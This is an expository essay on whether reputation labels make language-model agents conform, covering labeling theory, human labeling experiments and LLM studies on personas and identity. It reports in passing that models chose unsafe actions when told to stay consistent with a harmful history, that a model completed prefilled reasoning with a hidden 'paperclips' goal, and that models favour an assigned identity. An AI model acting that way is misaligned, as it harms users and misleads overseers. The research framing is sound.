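# Do visible reputation labels make language model agents conform to them?

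## What is a reputation label, and what counts as conforming to it?

Reputation systems turn evidence of past conduct into signals that strangers can use. Buyers on eBay rate sellers, and later buyers look at the ratings before they pay. Passengers rate Uber drivers, and Uber may remove a driver whose rating falls below its threshold. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) explain in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation both informs people about someone they have never met and rewards or punishes that person. Several groups now want to extend reputation systems to AI agents, programs that book travel, negotiate contracts or manage investments on someone's behalf. One proposal, Ethereum's ERC-8004, ties an agent's identity, and therefore its ratings, to a wallet address.

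Labeling theory in sociology holds that labeling a person can push them towards the conduct the label names. If the same is true of AI agents, marking an agent as a "defector" in a registry would itself make the agent more likely to defect, and marking it as "reliable" would make it somewhat more reliable. Testing this requires first defining what a reputation label is and what counts as conforming to it.

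### Agents, context and memory

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A language model agent uses such a model to choose actions over several steps. Hu and colleagues list the agent's parts: the model's weights (numbers set during training), the code that runs the model at each step, the instructions, the tools, an external memory and the context. An operator can swap any of these while the agent keeps its name, so a label attached to the name may describe a configuration that no longer exists.

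The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent is in use, so a label can affect the model's next decision only by appearing in the context or by changing something else in it, such as a partner's reply.

External memory determines what later enters an agent's context. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives an input, retrieves stored material, acts, and then updates the store. The stored material includes single episodes, such as three occasions when a user corrected a date format, and distilled information, such as a note that this user prefers the day before the month. A reputation label is a distilled note about the agent itself.

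### From a record to a label

For example, an agent might play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the agent and another player choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behavior in language models, scores a history by adding 1 for each cooperation and subtracting 1 for each defection. A score of +3 or more is high, and a score of −3 or less is low. The histories in *SODE* are short, with scores between −5 and +5, but the same cut-offs work for ten rounds, with the words "reliable", "mixed" and "defector" for high, middle and low scores.

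| Form | This agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | C C D C C C C D C C | Who the partners were and what they did |
| Score | +6 | The order of the acts |
| Label | "reliable" | The size of the score: +4 and +10 earn the same word |

A reputation label need not be calculated. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had agents write reputations for themselves and one another, each a short description with a number from −1 to 1. One sample description calls an agent "too self-centered", a judgment of character that goes well beyond a count of defections.

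### The counterfactual test

An agent conforms to a label when it acts more as the label says than it would have acted with the same record and no label. Write h for the record and Y for the share of later acts that are of the kind the label names. Then:

conformity = E[Y | h, do(label shown)] − E[Y | h, do(no label)]

E stands for the average over many runs, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the condition instead of observing it. A positive result means conformity, zero means no effect, and a negative result means defiance. The formula adapts one used for predictions about people in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022). In the paper's running example, a lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

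Under this test, an agent can conform to a label that doesn't describe most of its behavior. Suppose an agent labeled "defector" defects in 40% of later rounds, but would have defected in 25% with the same record and no label. It has conformed by 15 percentage points. An agent labeled "reliable" that cooperates in 90% of rounds with or without the label has not conformed.

The words "same record" matter because records can change behavior on their own. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a public goods game, in which players may contribute to a pool that the game multiplies and shares out equally. Showing the models records of past rounds lowered the average contribution rate by 12 to 22 points, depending on how far the model's training had gone and on whether the prompt announced a final round. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may account for some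 of the difference. An experimenter who compared agents that see both record and label with agents that see neither could easily attribute a change of that size to the label when the record caused it, or miss a label effect that the record had cancelled out.

If the whole record is in the agent's context, a label computed from it by a known rule adds no facts, so any change in conduct must come from the labeling itself or from what the agent expects to follow from it. But Du points out that agents that repeatedly summarize their own history lose rare details at each pass. After a few passes, the summary may still include the word "reliable" but omit two defections. The label then gives the agent new information, so a test has to specify how much of the record the agent can still read.

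### Prediction without influence

Agents that never read their labels can still appear to conform to them. Suppose agent A cooperates in each round with a probability of 90% and agent B with a probability of 30%. Over ten rounds, A earns the label "reliable" about 99% of the time, and B earns "defector" about 65% of the time. In the next ten rounds, A will again cooperate about nine times and B about three. In a large population with equal numbers of both types, the agents labeled "reliable" would go on to cooperate in 89% of rounds and those labeled "defector" in 30%, a 59-point gap that the labels did not cause.

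A mismatch between an agent's label and its later behavior doesn't prove that the agent is defying the label, either. An agent that cooperates half the time will, by luck, cooperate in seven or more rounds out of ten about one time in six. If it is labeled "reliable" as a result and then returns to cooperating in about five rounds out of ten, an observer might mistake the drop for defiance.

When a fixed rule computes the label, every agent with a given record carries the same label, so more observations of the same kind won't include agents with the same record but different labels to compare. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, in general, data collected under such a rule cannot separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it. Randomly showing the label to some agents and withholding it from others with the same record can separate the two. *Performative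 Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two easily confused reasons a predictor can do well: learning, where it has found a pattern, and steering, where it has moved people towards its forecast.

Ren and colleagues' results illustrate this confusion. In all three of their scenarios, agents with better reputations cooperated more. The researchers interpreted this as a feedback loop in which a good reputation motivates further cooperation. But the reputations summarized how much the agents had cooperated. The prompts also described half of the twenty agents as self-interested and the other half as altruistic, and each agent drew on this description when it wrote its own reputation. The difference in starting character could therefore produce much of the correlation.

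Their ablation is better evidence. Removing reputations from the system reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 93% to 46%. But this removed both each agent's evaluation of itself and its evaluations of others, which agents also used to choose partners. The drop shows that reputation as a whole mattered, but not whether an agent's own label did.

The psychologist Lee Jussim concludes in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* that people's expectations of others match reality mainly because they reflect what those others are already like, and that self-fulfilling prophecies are real but weak on average. It is uncertain whether this carries over to language models, since an agent may be shown its label at every decision, which is rarely true of a person.

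### Four ways a label could change conduct

The first possibility is a self-description effect, in which the agent treats the label as a description of itself and acts accordingly. Telling a model who it is can change its output. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a persona, a character it is told to have, raised the toxicity of its text up to sixfold. That effect may not carry over to reputation labels, because a label is a judgment of what the agent has already done rather than a role to play.

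A label could also work as an incentive if the agent expects its reputation to bring reward or punishment. Jung and colleagues told models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma either that future opponents would see their choice or that the choice was anonymous. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 points in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by 3.9 points in ordinary instruction-tuned models. The models saw no score or label of their own, so self-description can't explain the increase. The effect of incentives also depends on the game. Liu and colleagues held the record fixed and changed only what the prompt said about future rounds. The prospect of further play raised restraint in the use of a shared resource by about 15 points but barely changed average contributions to the public pool.

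Peer effects occur when a label changes how other agents treat the agent it describes. In Jung and colleagues' study, reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that a counterpart's reputation affected cooperation over repeated rounds. A label can sway peers even when it is false. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents saw labels naming one another's model family, and when the labels were wrong, the influence of a peer's vote depended on the announced family rather than the true one. If an agent reciprocates its partners' behavior, a bad label leads them to defect more, so it defects more in return and comes to fit the label without having seen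 it.

Finally, labels may affect later models through training, because registry entries and logs are text that developers may train on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general loop, in which a model's predictions change the world and the model is then retrained on data from the changed world. If a registry published thousands of pages calling a certain model a defector, and that model's successor learned from them, the change would be in the successor's weights. A lesson that exists only in the context disappears when someone clears the context. Hu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told in its prompt that it has been in jail, and that may write contrite sentences until the reset.

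### Descriptions, instructions, and who sees the label

The formula above measures the sum of all the effects present, and varying who sees the label helps to separate them. If only the partners see the label and the agent does not know it exists, any change in the agent's conduct within the game must come from the peer effect. If only the agent sees the label and knows that nobody else ever will, this removes the peer effect and most of the incentive.

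A label also differs from an instruction to play a role, and Jung and colleagues' experiments contain both. A line that gives an opponent's public score as +3 is a description. In another test, the prompt tells some agents to act like a "Resilient Cooperator". If one of those agents then cooperates, it has followed an instruction, which doesn't show that a description would have had the same effect.

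Telling a model to stay consistent with its history can have a much larger effect than only showing it that history. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios, each with three harmful actions as the prior history and a choice of two safe and two unsafe next steps. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Other models were less consistently safe under the neutral prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafe steps in 76% of scenarios. The scenarios imposed the history on the models and gave it no label, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the wording of labels. Still, a registry entry that reads "this agent defects" is clearly a different treatment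 from a prompt that reads "act in keeping with your reputation as a defector".

### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would give a language model agent a label computed from its own conduct and vary only whether the agent sees it. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a related result for agents that learn by trial and error and are not language models. At any level of the opponent's reputation, an agent was more likely to cooperate when its own reputation was higher. But that reputation is a number that acquired its meaning through rewards in training, not a word the agent could identify with, and incentives alone may explain the result.

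For language models, we have to piece the answer together from experiments that assign the agent an identity, show a record without a label, train the model on descriptions of conduct, label the agent's partner, or tell the agent that it is being scored. Effects found in such experiments can shrink when the incentives change. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) separated the effect of an arbitrary group label from that of shared history. Among the twelve models that favored their own group because of the label, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points for themselves. Group labels are not reputation labels, but this result is a reason to trust a label effect more when the agent had something to lose by conforming.

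## Do labels change how people behave?

Between the 1940s and the 1960s, American sociologists developed the idea that labeling people can make them behave as the label describes. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea on charity donors, schoolchildren, voters and convicted offenders. None of these results transfers directly to language models. But the research on people includes an experiment that has not been done with agents, in which researchers labeled participants for what they had just done, chose at random who heard the label, and then recorded what the participants did next.

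### The theory from Merton to Link

Robert Merton described the general pattern in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his best-known example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. The false rumor becomes true entirely through what the depositors do, since a bank has no beliefs about itself that the rumor could change.

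In *Social Pathology* (1951), Edwin Lemert explained how something similar could happen to a person who breaks a rule. He called the initial rule-breaking primary deviation. It can have many causes, and the person doesn't see it as part of who they are. For example, a teenager might steal from a shop on a dare. Others punish and avoid the teenager, who steals again and draws harsher penalties. Eventually the teenager accepts the role of thief and builds a life around it. Lemert called the stealing at this stage secondary deviation, because it has become a response to other people's reactions.

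Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) concentrated on the people who apply the label. Because some people break rules unnoticed and others are falsely accused, Becker defined deviant behavior as "behavior that people so label." Once someone is labeled, others may treat the label as the most important fact about that person, and assume that someone who has stolen will also lie. Employers turn the person away and law-abiding friends keep their distance, so crime may be one of the few ways left to earn a living.

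Bruce Link and colleagues modified labeling theory in 1989 to explain how a psychiatric diagnosis affects people. Most people grow up believing that others look down on mental patients, and someone who receives a diagnosis then has reason to apply that belief to themselves. They may hide their treatment or avoid company because they expect rejection, and so lose friends and chances of work even if nobody has rejected them. Link's group argued that these losses leave patients more vulnerable to further episodes. This was a more modest claim than that of earlier labeling theorists, who had argued that labels could themselves produce lasting mental illness.

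Three of the four effects defined earlier appear in these accounts. Lemert's teenager comes to see himself as a thief, which is a self-description effect. Becker's employers and friends produce a peer effect. Link's patients act on how they expect others to treat them, which is closest to an incentive effect.

### When only the labeled person hears the label

*Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) reports a field experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that closely resembles the counterfactual test. A woman collecting for the Heart Association went door to door asking for donations. She told a random half of the donors that they were generous and handed them a card about what charitable people do. She told a random half of those who refused that they were uncharitable. Everyone else got only a health leaflet. One to two weeks later, a man collecting for a multiple sclerosis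 charity visited the same people. He did not know who had been labeled, so he could not treat the labeled people differently.

| Response to the first charity | Label | People | Average gift to the second charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Charitable | 37 | $0.70 |
| Gave | None | 62 | $0.41 |
| Refused | Uncharitable | 27 | $0.23 |
| Refused | None | 27 | $0.33 |

The charitable label raised the average gift by 29 cents. The uncharitable label lowered it by 10 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Kraut suggests that people may have accepted the compliment and rejected the insult. Gifts from the refusers were also very low to begin with, so they had little room to fall.

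Uneven dropout weakens the result. The second canvasser failed to reach 38% of the donors who had heard the label, compared with 17% or 18% of each other group. Kraut assumed that these absences had nothing to do with the labels. But under the extreme assumption that every labeled donor the canvasser missed would have given nothing, the average for labeled donors would have been about 43 cents, and nearly all of the difference would disappear.

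Even if the effect is real, it may not come from self-concept. People may simply repeat what earned them a pleasant compliment. Kraut reasoned that if labels made people more sensitive to approval, they would widen the gap between what people gave to a canvasser who seemed to care about the cause and what they gave to one who seemed bored. The second canvasser played one of these two parts at random. People tended to give more to the keen canvasser, but the labels did not widen the gap. Kraut warns that the two performances may have differed in other ways, such as persuasiveness, so the result doesn't rule out the approval explanation.

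Kraut also proposed that a label may work by drawing people's attention to what they have done. Among people who heard no label, gifts to the first charity were almost unrelated to gifts to the second. Among labeled people the correlation was 0.64, although Kraut cautions that the comparison overstates the effect. People may not usually infer anything about their character from a small donation until someone else does so aloud. A label may have less of this effect on an agent that can already read its whole record.

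Burger and Caldwell (2003) measured self-concept directly in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. They paid some people $1 to sign a petition about homelessness and asked others to sign without pay. The paid signers were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to work on a canned food drive. This fits the idea that people infer what they are like from what they do, and discount an act when they have another explanation for it, such as payment.

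A label may not need to be accurate to have an effect. *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) compared fifth graders who were told they were neat and tidy with a group told they should be and a group told neither. According to Cass's (2014) summary, each group was a single class and the messages continued for eight days. Before the messages began, only 15% of the class that would be called tidy put a used worksheet in the bin as instructed, compared with 16% and 20% in the other two classes. Calling the children tidy improved their behavior considerably more than urging them to be tidy. Cass reports that the improvement was still there two weeks later, while the class urged to be tidy had slipped slightly below the class that heard neither message.

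Each message went to only one class, so a difference between teachers or groups of friends could account for much of this. In a second experiment, on mathematics with second graders, telling children that they had the ability or the motivation to do well worked better than urging them, but so did rewarding them for solving problems. Miller and colleagues suggest that urging often fails because it implies that the child is not yet what they should be. Language models may differ from children here, since adding one instruction to stay consistent with a harmful history had a very large effect on several of the models that Rodríguez Salgado tested.

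The grammar of a label might also affect behavior. A record contains verbs ("defected three times"), while a label is often a noun ("defector"), which suggests a more permanent trait. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues tested this difference on voters. Before an election, they asked some people how important it was "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". Among 88 Californians, turnout was 95.5% in the noun group and 81.8% in the verb group. Among 214 people in New Jersey, it was 89.9% and 79.0%.

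In *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) asked 4,468 registered voters the same questions by telephone before primary elections in three states. The noun wording did not raise turnout, which was 30.1% after the noun and 31.1% after the verb. However, people who heard the noun expressed more favorable views of taking part on seven of the ten questions.

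Bryan's team replied that few people care about being a voter in a primary, and that nearly half of these primaries were uncontested. Gerber's team then ran a second experiment around more prominent elections and again reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalyzed the data in 270 ways that they considered reasonable. The median gain from the noun wording was 3.6 points, and about half of the analyses were statistically significant. But Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, ran a large experiment with a preplanned analysis during the 2016 presidential election and found no evidence of a gain, even in competitive states. The original gains of 11 and 14 points were almost certainly too large, and the true effect may be zero.

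### When only other people see the label

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published the Pygmalion study, in which they told teachers that certain pupils were about to make dramatic gains in IQ. They had picked these "late bloomers" at random. By the end of the year the bloomers had gained more than their classmates, especially in the earlier grades. The natural explanation was that the teachers had treated these pupils differently, since the researchers had given them the names.

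*Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) reports that critics found five bloomers in the data whose scores are hard to believe, including one who rose from 17 to 110 and another who rose from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappears. Rosenthal himself repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect.

Later experiments established that such prophecies occur, in classrooms and elsewhere. About a third of the attempts produced a statistically significant effect, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined the first 345 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 between what someone expected and what happened, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in outcomes. The effect on IQ is much less certain. In his book chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering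 Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim notes that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since critics put the effect at zero and advocates rarely find a correlation much above 0.2.

Most of these experiments had to mislead the teachers. The expectations teachers form on their own are often accurate because they are based largely on pupils' past performance. Studies that follow such expectations over a school year and adjust for earlier achievement and motivation find standardized effects of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jussim estimates that accuracy explains between two-thirds and three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement, and that self-fulfilling prophecy explains the rest. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005), a review of the research, reaches a similar conclusion. Reputation labels computed from an agent's conduct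 are more like teachers' own expectations than like Rosenthal's random list.

Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, isolated the causal effect of teachers' expectations without misleading anyone. They used records of pupils in North Carolina, where teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-point scale. They estimated each teacher's general optimism from the pupils that teacher taught in other years, then compared the same pupil's scores under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. As a check, they confirmed that the optimism of a pupil's future teacher did not affect current scores.

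Teachers act on high expectations by being warmer, setting harder material and giving pupils more chances to succeed. Pupils may learn more as a direct result, or they may become more motivated and expect more of themselves. So a label that only others see can eventually change how people see themselves. Something similar happens at work. Hill and Jones cite research on grocery stores in which ethnic minority employees put in less effort when they were scheduled to work under managers biased against minorities.

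Some effects were much larger than the average. Jussim reports that some of the strongest occurred among African-American pupils, pupils from poorer backgrounds and pupils with a history of low achievement. Effects were also stronger when children had just entered an unfamiliar school setting, and when teachers were slow to revise their opinions. Diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" strongly influence teachers' expectations, presumably because they carry scientific authority. A score from an official registry might carry similar authority with other agents.

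Labels can also distort the evidence people use to judge whether the labels were right. Teachers' expectations predict the grades they give more strongly than they predict standardized test scores, even after adjusting for earlier achievement. Jussim attributes the difference to teachers grading in line with what they expected. The same could happen in a reputation system if raters see an agent's label before they rate it. An agent labeled a "defector" could then get bad ratings without defecting any more than before.

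### Criminal convictions and juvenile courts

Labeling theorists were mainly interested in crime, where researchers can't ethically assign convictions at random. Florida law provides a partial substitute for such an experiment. When a court finds someone guilty of a felony and sentences them to probation, the judge may withhold the formal conviction. The offender then keeps their civil rights and can lawfully say they have no felony conviction. According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, judges did this in about half of such cases.

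Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, compared later convictions among 95,919 men and women on probation, some formally labeled as convicted felons and some not. Those with the label were more likely to reoffend within two years. The difference was larger for women, white offenders and people who had reached 30 without a previous conviction, possibly because these groups had more social standing to lose.

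The difference may reflect selection, since judges presumably spare the defendants who seem least likely to offend again. Researchers can adjust for age, offense and criminal history, but not for everything a judge notices in court. Even if the label did cause the difference, it also brought legal restrictions and trouble finding work, so the result is weak evidence that the label changed how defendants saw themselves.

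Experiments with young offenders deal with the selection problem. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 of them, covering about 7,300 young people, in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010). Each experiment used random assignment, or a method meant to be nearly as good, to decide who went through the juvenile justice system and who was released or sent to a program outside it. Formal processing did not reduce later offending and, on average, slightly increased it. But besides applying a label, processing involves court hearings, supervision and sometimes the company of other offenders. Some of those diverted from court also received counseling or other services, which may have helped them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the whole experience of processing than about the label.

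A bad label could also deter. Kraut cites research from the 1960s suggesting that calling shoplifters thieves, without locking them up, may stop them from stealing again. Someone newly labeled knows that people are watching and that a second offense could have worse consequences. A label can therefore push a person both towards and away from the conduct it names, and an experiment may find no effect because the two effects cancel out. Petrosino's results suggest that for young offenders, deterrence is not the stronger effect on average. It may be stronger where the label threatens future income without cutting the person off from honest work.

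### Can labeling set off a spiral?

In 1964 the criminologist Leslie Wilkins proposed that a strong reaction to minor deviance can make the deviance worse, which provokes a stronger reaction. Sociologists call this deviancy amplification. Stanley Cohen applied the idea to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose clashes in the 1960s received heavy press coverage. After the first reports, incidents that would once have gone unnoticed became news. Public alarm led to tougher policing and sentencing, which isolated the young people further and gave them more reason to identify with their group.

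Part of such a spiral can appear in the records without any change in behavior. If police watch a labeled group more closely, they will record more of its offenses. Chiricos and colleagues measured reoffending by new convictions, so closer attention to people with felony records might account for some of the difference they found.

Classroom evidence gives little support to the idea that the effects of labels usually build on themselves. Jussim describes expectancy effects in general as "small, fragile and fleeting", and Hill and Jones found no sign that gains from an optimistic teacher lasted into later years, with one exception. When pupils had the same teacher two years running, the teacher's high expectations in the first year had an even larger effect on scores in the second. Pupils normally get a fresh start with a new teacher, but an agent whose public label follows it to every new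 partner might not, so the fading of these effects in schools is only weak evidence that they would fade in a registry.

### The name of the game

Labels can apply to situations as well as to people. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested both in *The Name of the Game* (2004). They asked dormitory advisers at an American university which of their students were most likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and which were most likely to defect. These students then played several rounds of the game, which the researchers called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were identical.

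In the first round, players cooperated roughly twice as often under the name "Community Game". Students whom advisers had picked as cooperators did not cooperate noticeably more than those picked as defectors. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their flight instructors' predictions, had similar results. A name like "Community Game" suggests how to behave and how the other player will behave, so it can make cooperation seem safer.

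The experiment tested whether a reputation predicts conduct, not what happens when people learn their own reputation. The advisers knew the students from daily life rather than from earlier games, and a record of past rounds might have predicted conduct much better. Still, the naming effect was large enough to concern anyone testing labels on agents. If the prompt that contains the label "reliable" also makes the game sound more cooperative, the experimenter may mistake the description's effect for the label's.

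### How much of the theory holds up?

The best-supported part of the theory is that beliefs about a person can change how that person performs. Many experimenters have tested this by planting such beliefs at random and measuring the results. The effect is usually small, and larger effects occur mostly among people who were already at a disadvantage. Formal labels plausibly cause harm, but that harm is hard to separate from the effects of the restrictions and punishments that come with them.

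There is less evidence that people change because they accept a label as a description of themselves. That evidence relies heavily on small experiments from the 1970s, which support the effect more strongly for flattering labels. Jussim likewise reports that high expectations are more likely to help pupils than low ones are to harm them. These findings are a weak basis for a theory meant to explain crime, where the labels are damaging, and none of the experiments followed anyone through Lemert's full sequence from a first offense to a deviant identity. If agents resembled people, a public "defector" label would be more likely to change an agent's conduct through how its partners treated it than through how it saw itself.

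## Does telling a language model who it is change what it does?

Labeling theory holds that a label works partly by changing how people see themselves. A label can affect a language model even if the model has no self-image. Developers first train a model to predict how a text continues, and the continuation depends on who is speaking. A label in the context is evidence about the speaker, so if it describes someone who breaks promises, the most probable next action may be a broken promise.

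### How a label could pick out a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this idea to AI assistants. A model is first trained to predict text, such as the next post in a forum thread, which requires it to represent the writer's goals, habits and style. In this stage it learns to imitate a vast range of real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. In the researchers' view, this second stage selects and refines one of the existing characters rather than replacing them, and that character's traits largely determine how the finished assistant behaves.

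In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-players. They gave the example of a game of twenty questions in which the user has to guess an object. The model need not have chosen an object at the start, so if the user goes back and asks for the answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its replies so far. Similarly, a context may narrow the range of characters a model could be playing without reducing it to one.

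Marks and colleagues give an example of how little text this can take. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, stopping partway through a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway AIs in stories. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. More likely, the unfinished sentence implied a scheming AI and the model filled in the rest from fiction. The answer it then gave the user was still harmless.

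### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a character once a label has appeared:

P(character | label) = P(label | character) × P(character) / P(label)

Suppose the model could be playing one of two characters in a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator or an opportunist. Its training makes the cooperator more likely at first. But in the texts it learned from, people use the word "defector" for opportunists far more often than for cooperators.

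| Character | Probability before the label | Chance of being called "defector" | Probability after the label | Cooperates in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 80% | 5% | 25% | 90% of rounds |
| Opportunist | 20% | 60% | 75% | 30% of rounds |

The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third. It is 0.04 for the cooperator and 0.12 for the opportunist, so the opportunist is now three times as likely as the cooperator. The label lowers expected cooperation from 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%) to 45%.

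That 33-point drop assumes that the agent knows nothing else about its past. Suppose it can also read that it defected in all three of its previous rounds, which is why it is labeled "defector". An opportunist defects seven times as often as a cooperator, so the three defections reduce the probability that the agent is a cooperator from 80% to about 1%, and its expected cooperation rate to 31%. The label adds no information to that record, so it should not change the agent's behavior. Even a model that wrongly counted the label as separate evidence would cooperate only about half a percentage point less.

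Real models may give a vivid word too much weight, and they can draw on many more than two characters. The word "defector" fits both an opportunist and a wrongly accused assistant determined to clear its name. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model might portray an assistant that believes people have mistreated it as resentful, or even vengeful. So the theory alone doesn't predict whether a bad label will lead to conformity or defiance. That depends on which characters the model associates with someone in that position.

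### Characters inside the network

If labels select characters, researchers should be able to detect this inside the model. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers have found such patterns for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Artificially strengthening a pattern makes the model show that trait. Examples of a trait can also raise or lower activity in its pattern, and so can system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places at the start of the context. This is good evidence that a prompt can change behavior by changing which traits the model represents, not only by suggesting words to repeat.

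Lu and colleagues found a related pattern, the Assistant Axis, with the usual assistant character at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When researchers push a model towards the other end, it seems to stop identifying as an AI. The axis exists before developers train the model to be an assistant, which supports the idea that this training selects from existing characters. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can also move a model away from the assistant end.

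Nobody appears to have measured whether a registry entry containing the word "defector" has a similar effect. The theory may also be incomplete, since Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. They warn that the patterns left over from early training may be the easiest to interpret, in which case current methods would find many of them and miss whatever else affects the model's behavior.

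### Personas in a game of trust

Since the 2023 finding that personas could make a model's text up to six times as toxic, experiments have also looked at the choices models make. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used a game with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where splitting means cooperating and stealing means defecting. They wrote 20 personas, each with a name, an age and a short backstory. One was a teacher who always keeps her word, and another was a friendly car salesman who thinks mainly of his own profit. Four small open models played each persona for 15 rounds, at two randomness settings, against a partner that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The two players exchanged messages before each choice.

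Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently. The self-interested personas stole more often, but the "analytical" group split least. That group contained only two personas, one of them a man who loves taking risks.

The effect of a persona also depended on the model. Two of the four, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most games, while the two Gemma models used a wider range of strategies. This suggests that many personas have little effect on a model that already tends strongly to cooperate. It doesn't prove that phi4 and Ministral ignored their backstories, because the games in which they didn't always split may have been the ones with selfish personas.

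Leon and colleagues compared personas with one another, but not with an agent that had no persona, so we can't tell from their results how far a backstory moved a model from its usual behavior. The agents also talked to each other, so a friendly character may get friendlier replies and cooperate because of them, which would be a peer effect. Ministral often ended its messages by saying what it was about to do, which gave its partner a chance to do the same.

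They also cite an experiment by Sakai and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personalities and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agreeable personality could lead all three to cooperate. The experiment included a newer model, but telling a model to be agreeable is close to telling it to cooperate.

### False names

A model's name is closer to a reputation label, because "You are ChatGPT" describes the model without telling it to do anything. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used this line to test whether models favor the identity they are given. They gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. They counted how often it paired its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones. A model with no preference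 would do so about half the time.

GPT-4o strongly favored itself on its public website, but not when the researchers used the interface for developers. Unlike the developer interface, the website adds a system prompt that names the model. So the researchers added one line telling the model who it was, to see whether the preference would return. The line gave either the model's true name or a rival's. In a separate test, they had the model rate two similar candidates for a marketing job on a seven-point scale. One candidate had praised GPT and the other had praised Gemini.

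| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Word pairings that favor GPT over Gemini | Rating of the candidate who praised GPT, minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | Not tested |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | +0.18 |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% | −0.07 |

The false name reversed the word pairings almost completely, but moved the difference between the candidates' ratings by only a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues ran twelve versions of the rating test with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, some of them about security software or medical chatbots. Across these versions, the difference shifted by 0.06 to 0.70 points, always towards the assigned identity. The researchers note that models use only a narrow part of such scales, so a small shift can still change which option scores higher. They estimate that the models' answers favored the option matching the assigned identity about 66%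 of the time.

The models probably treated the name they were given as their own, rather than responding to pleasant associations with the word "ChatGPT". The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference and often strengthened the preference for the rival. When the researchers told models that they were Kingo, an AI that doesn't exist, the models favored Kingo.

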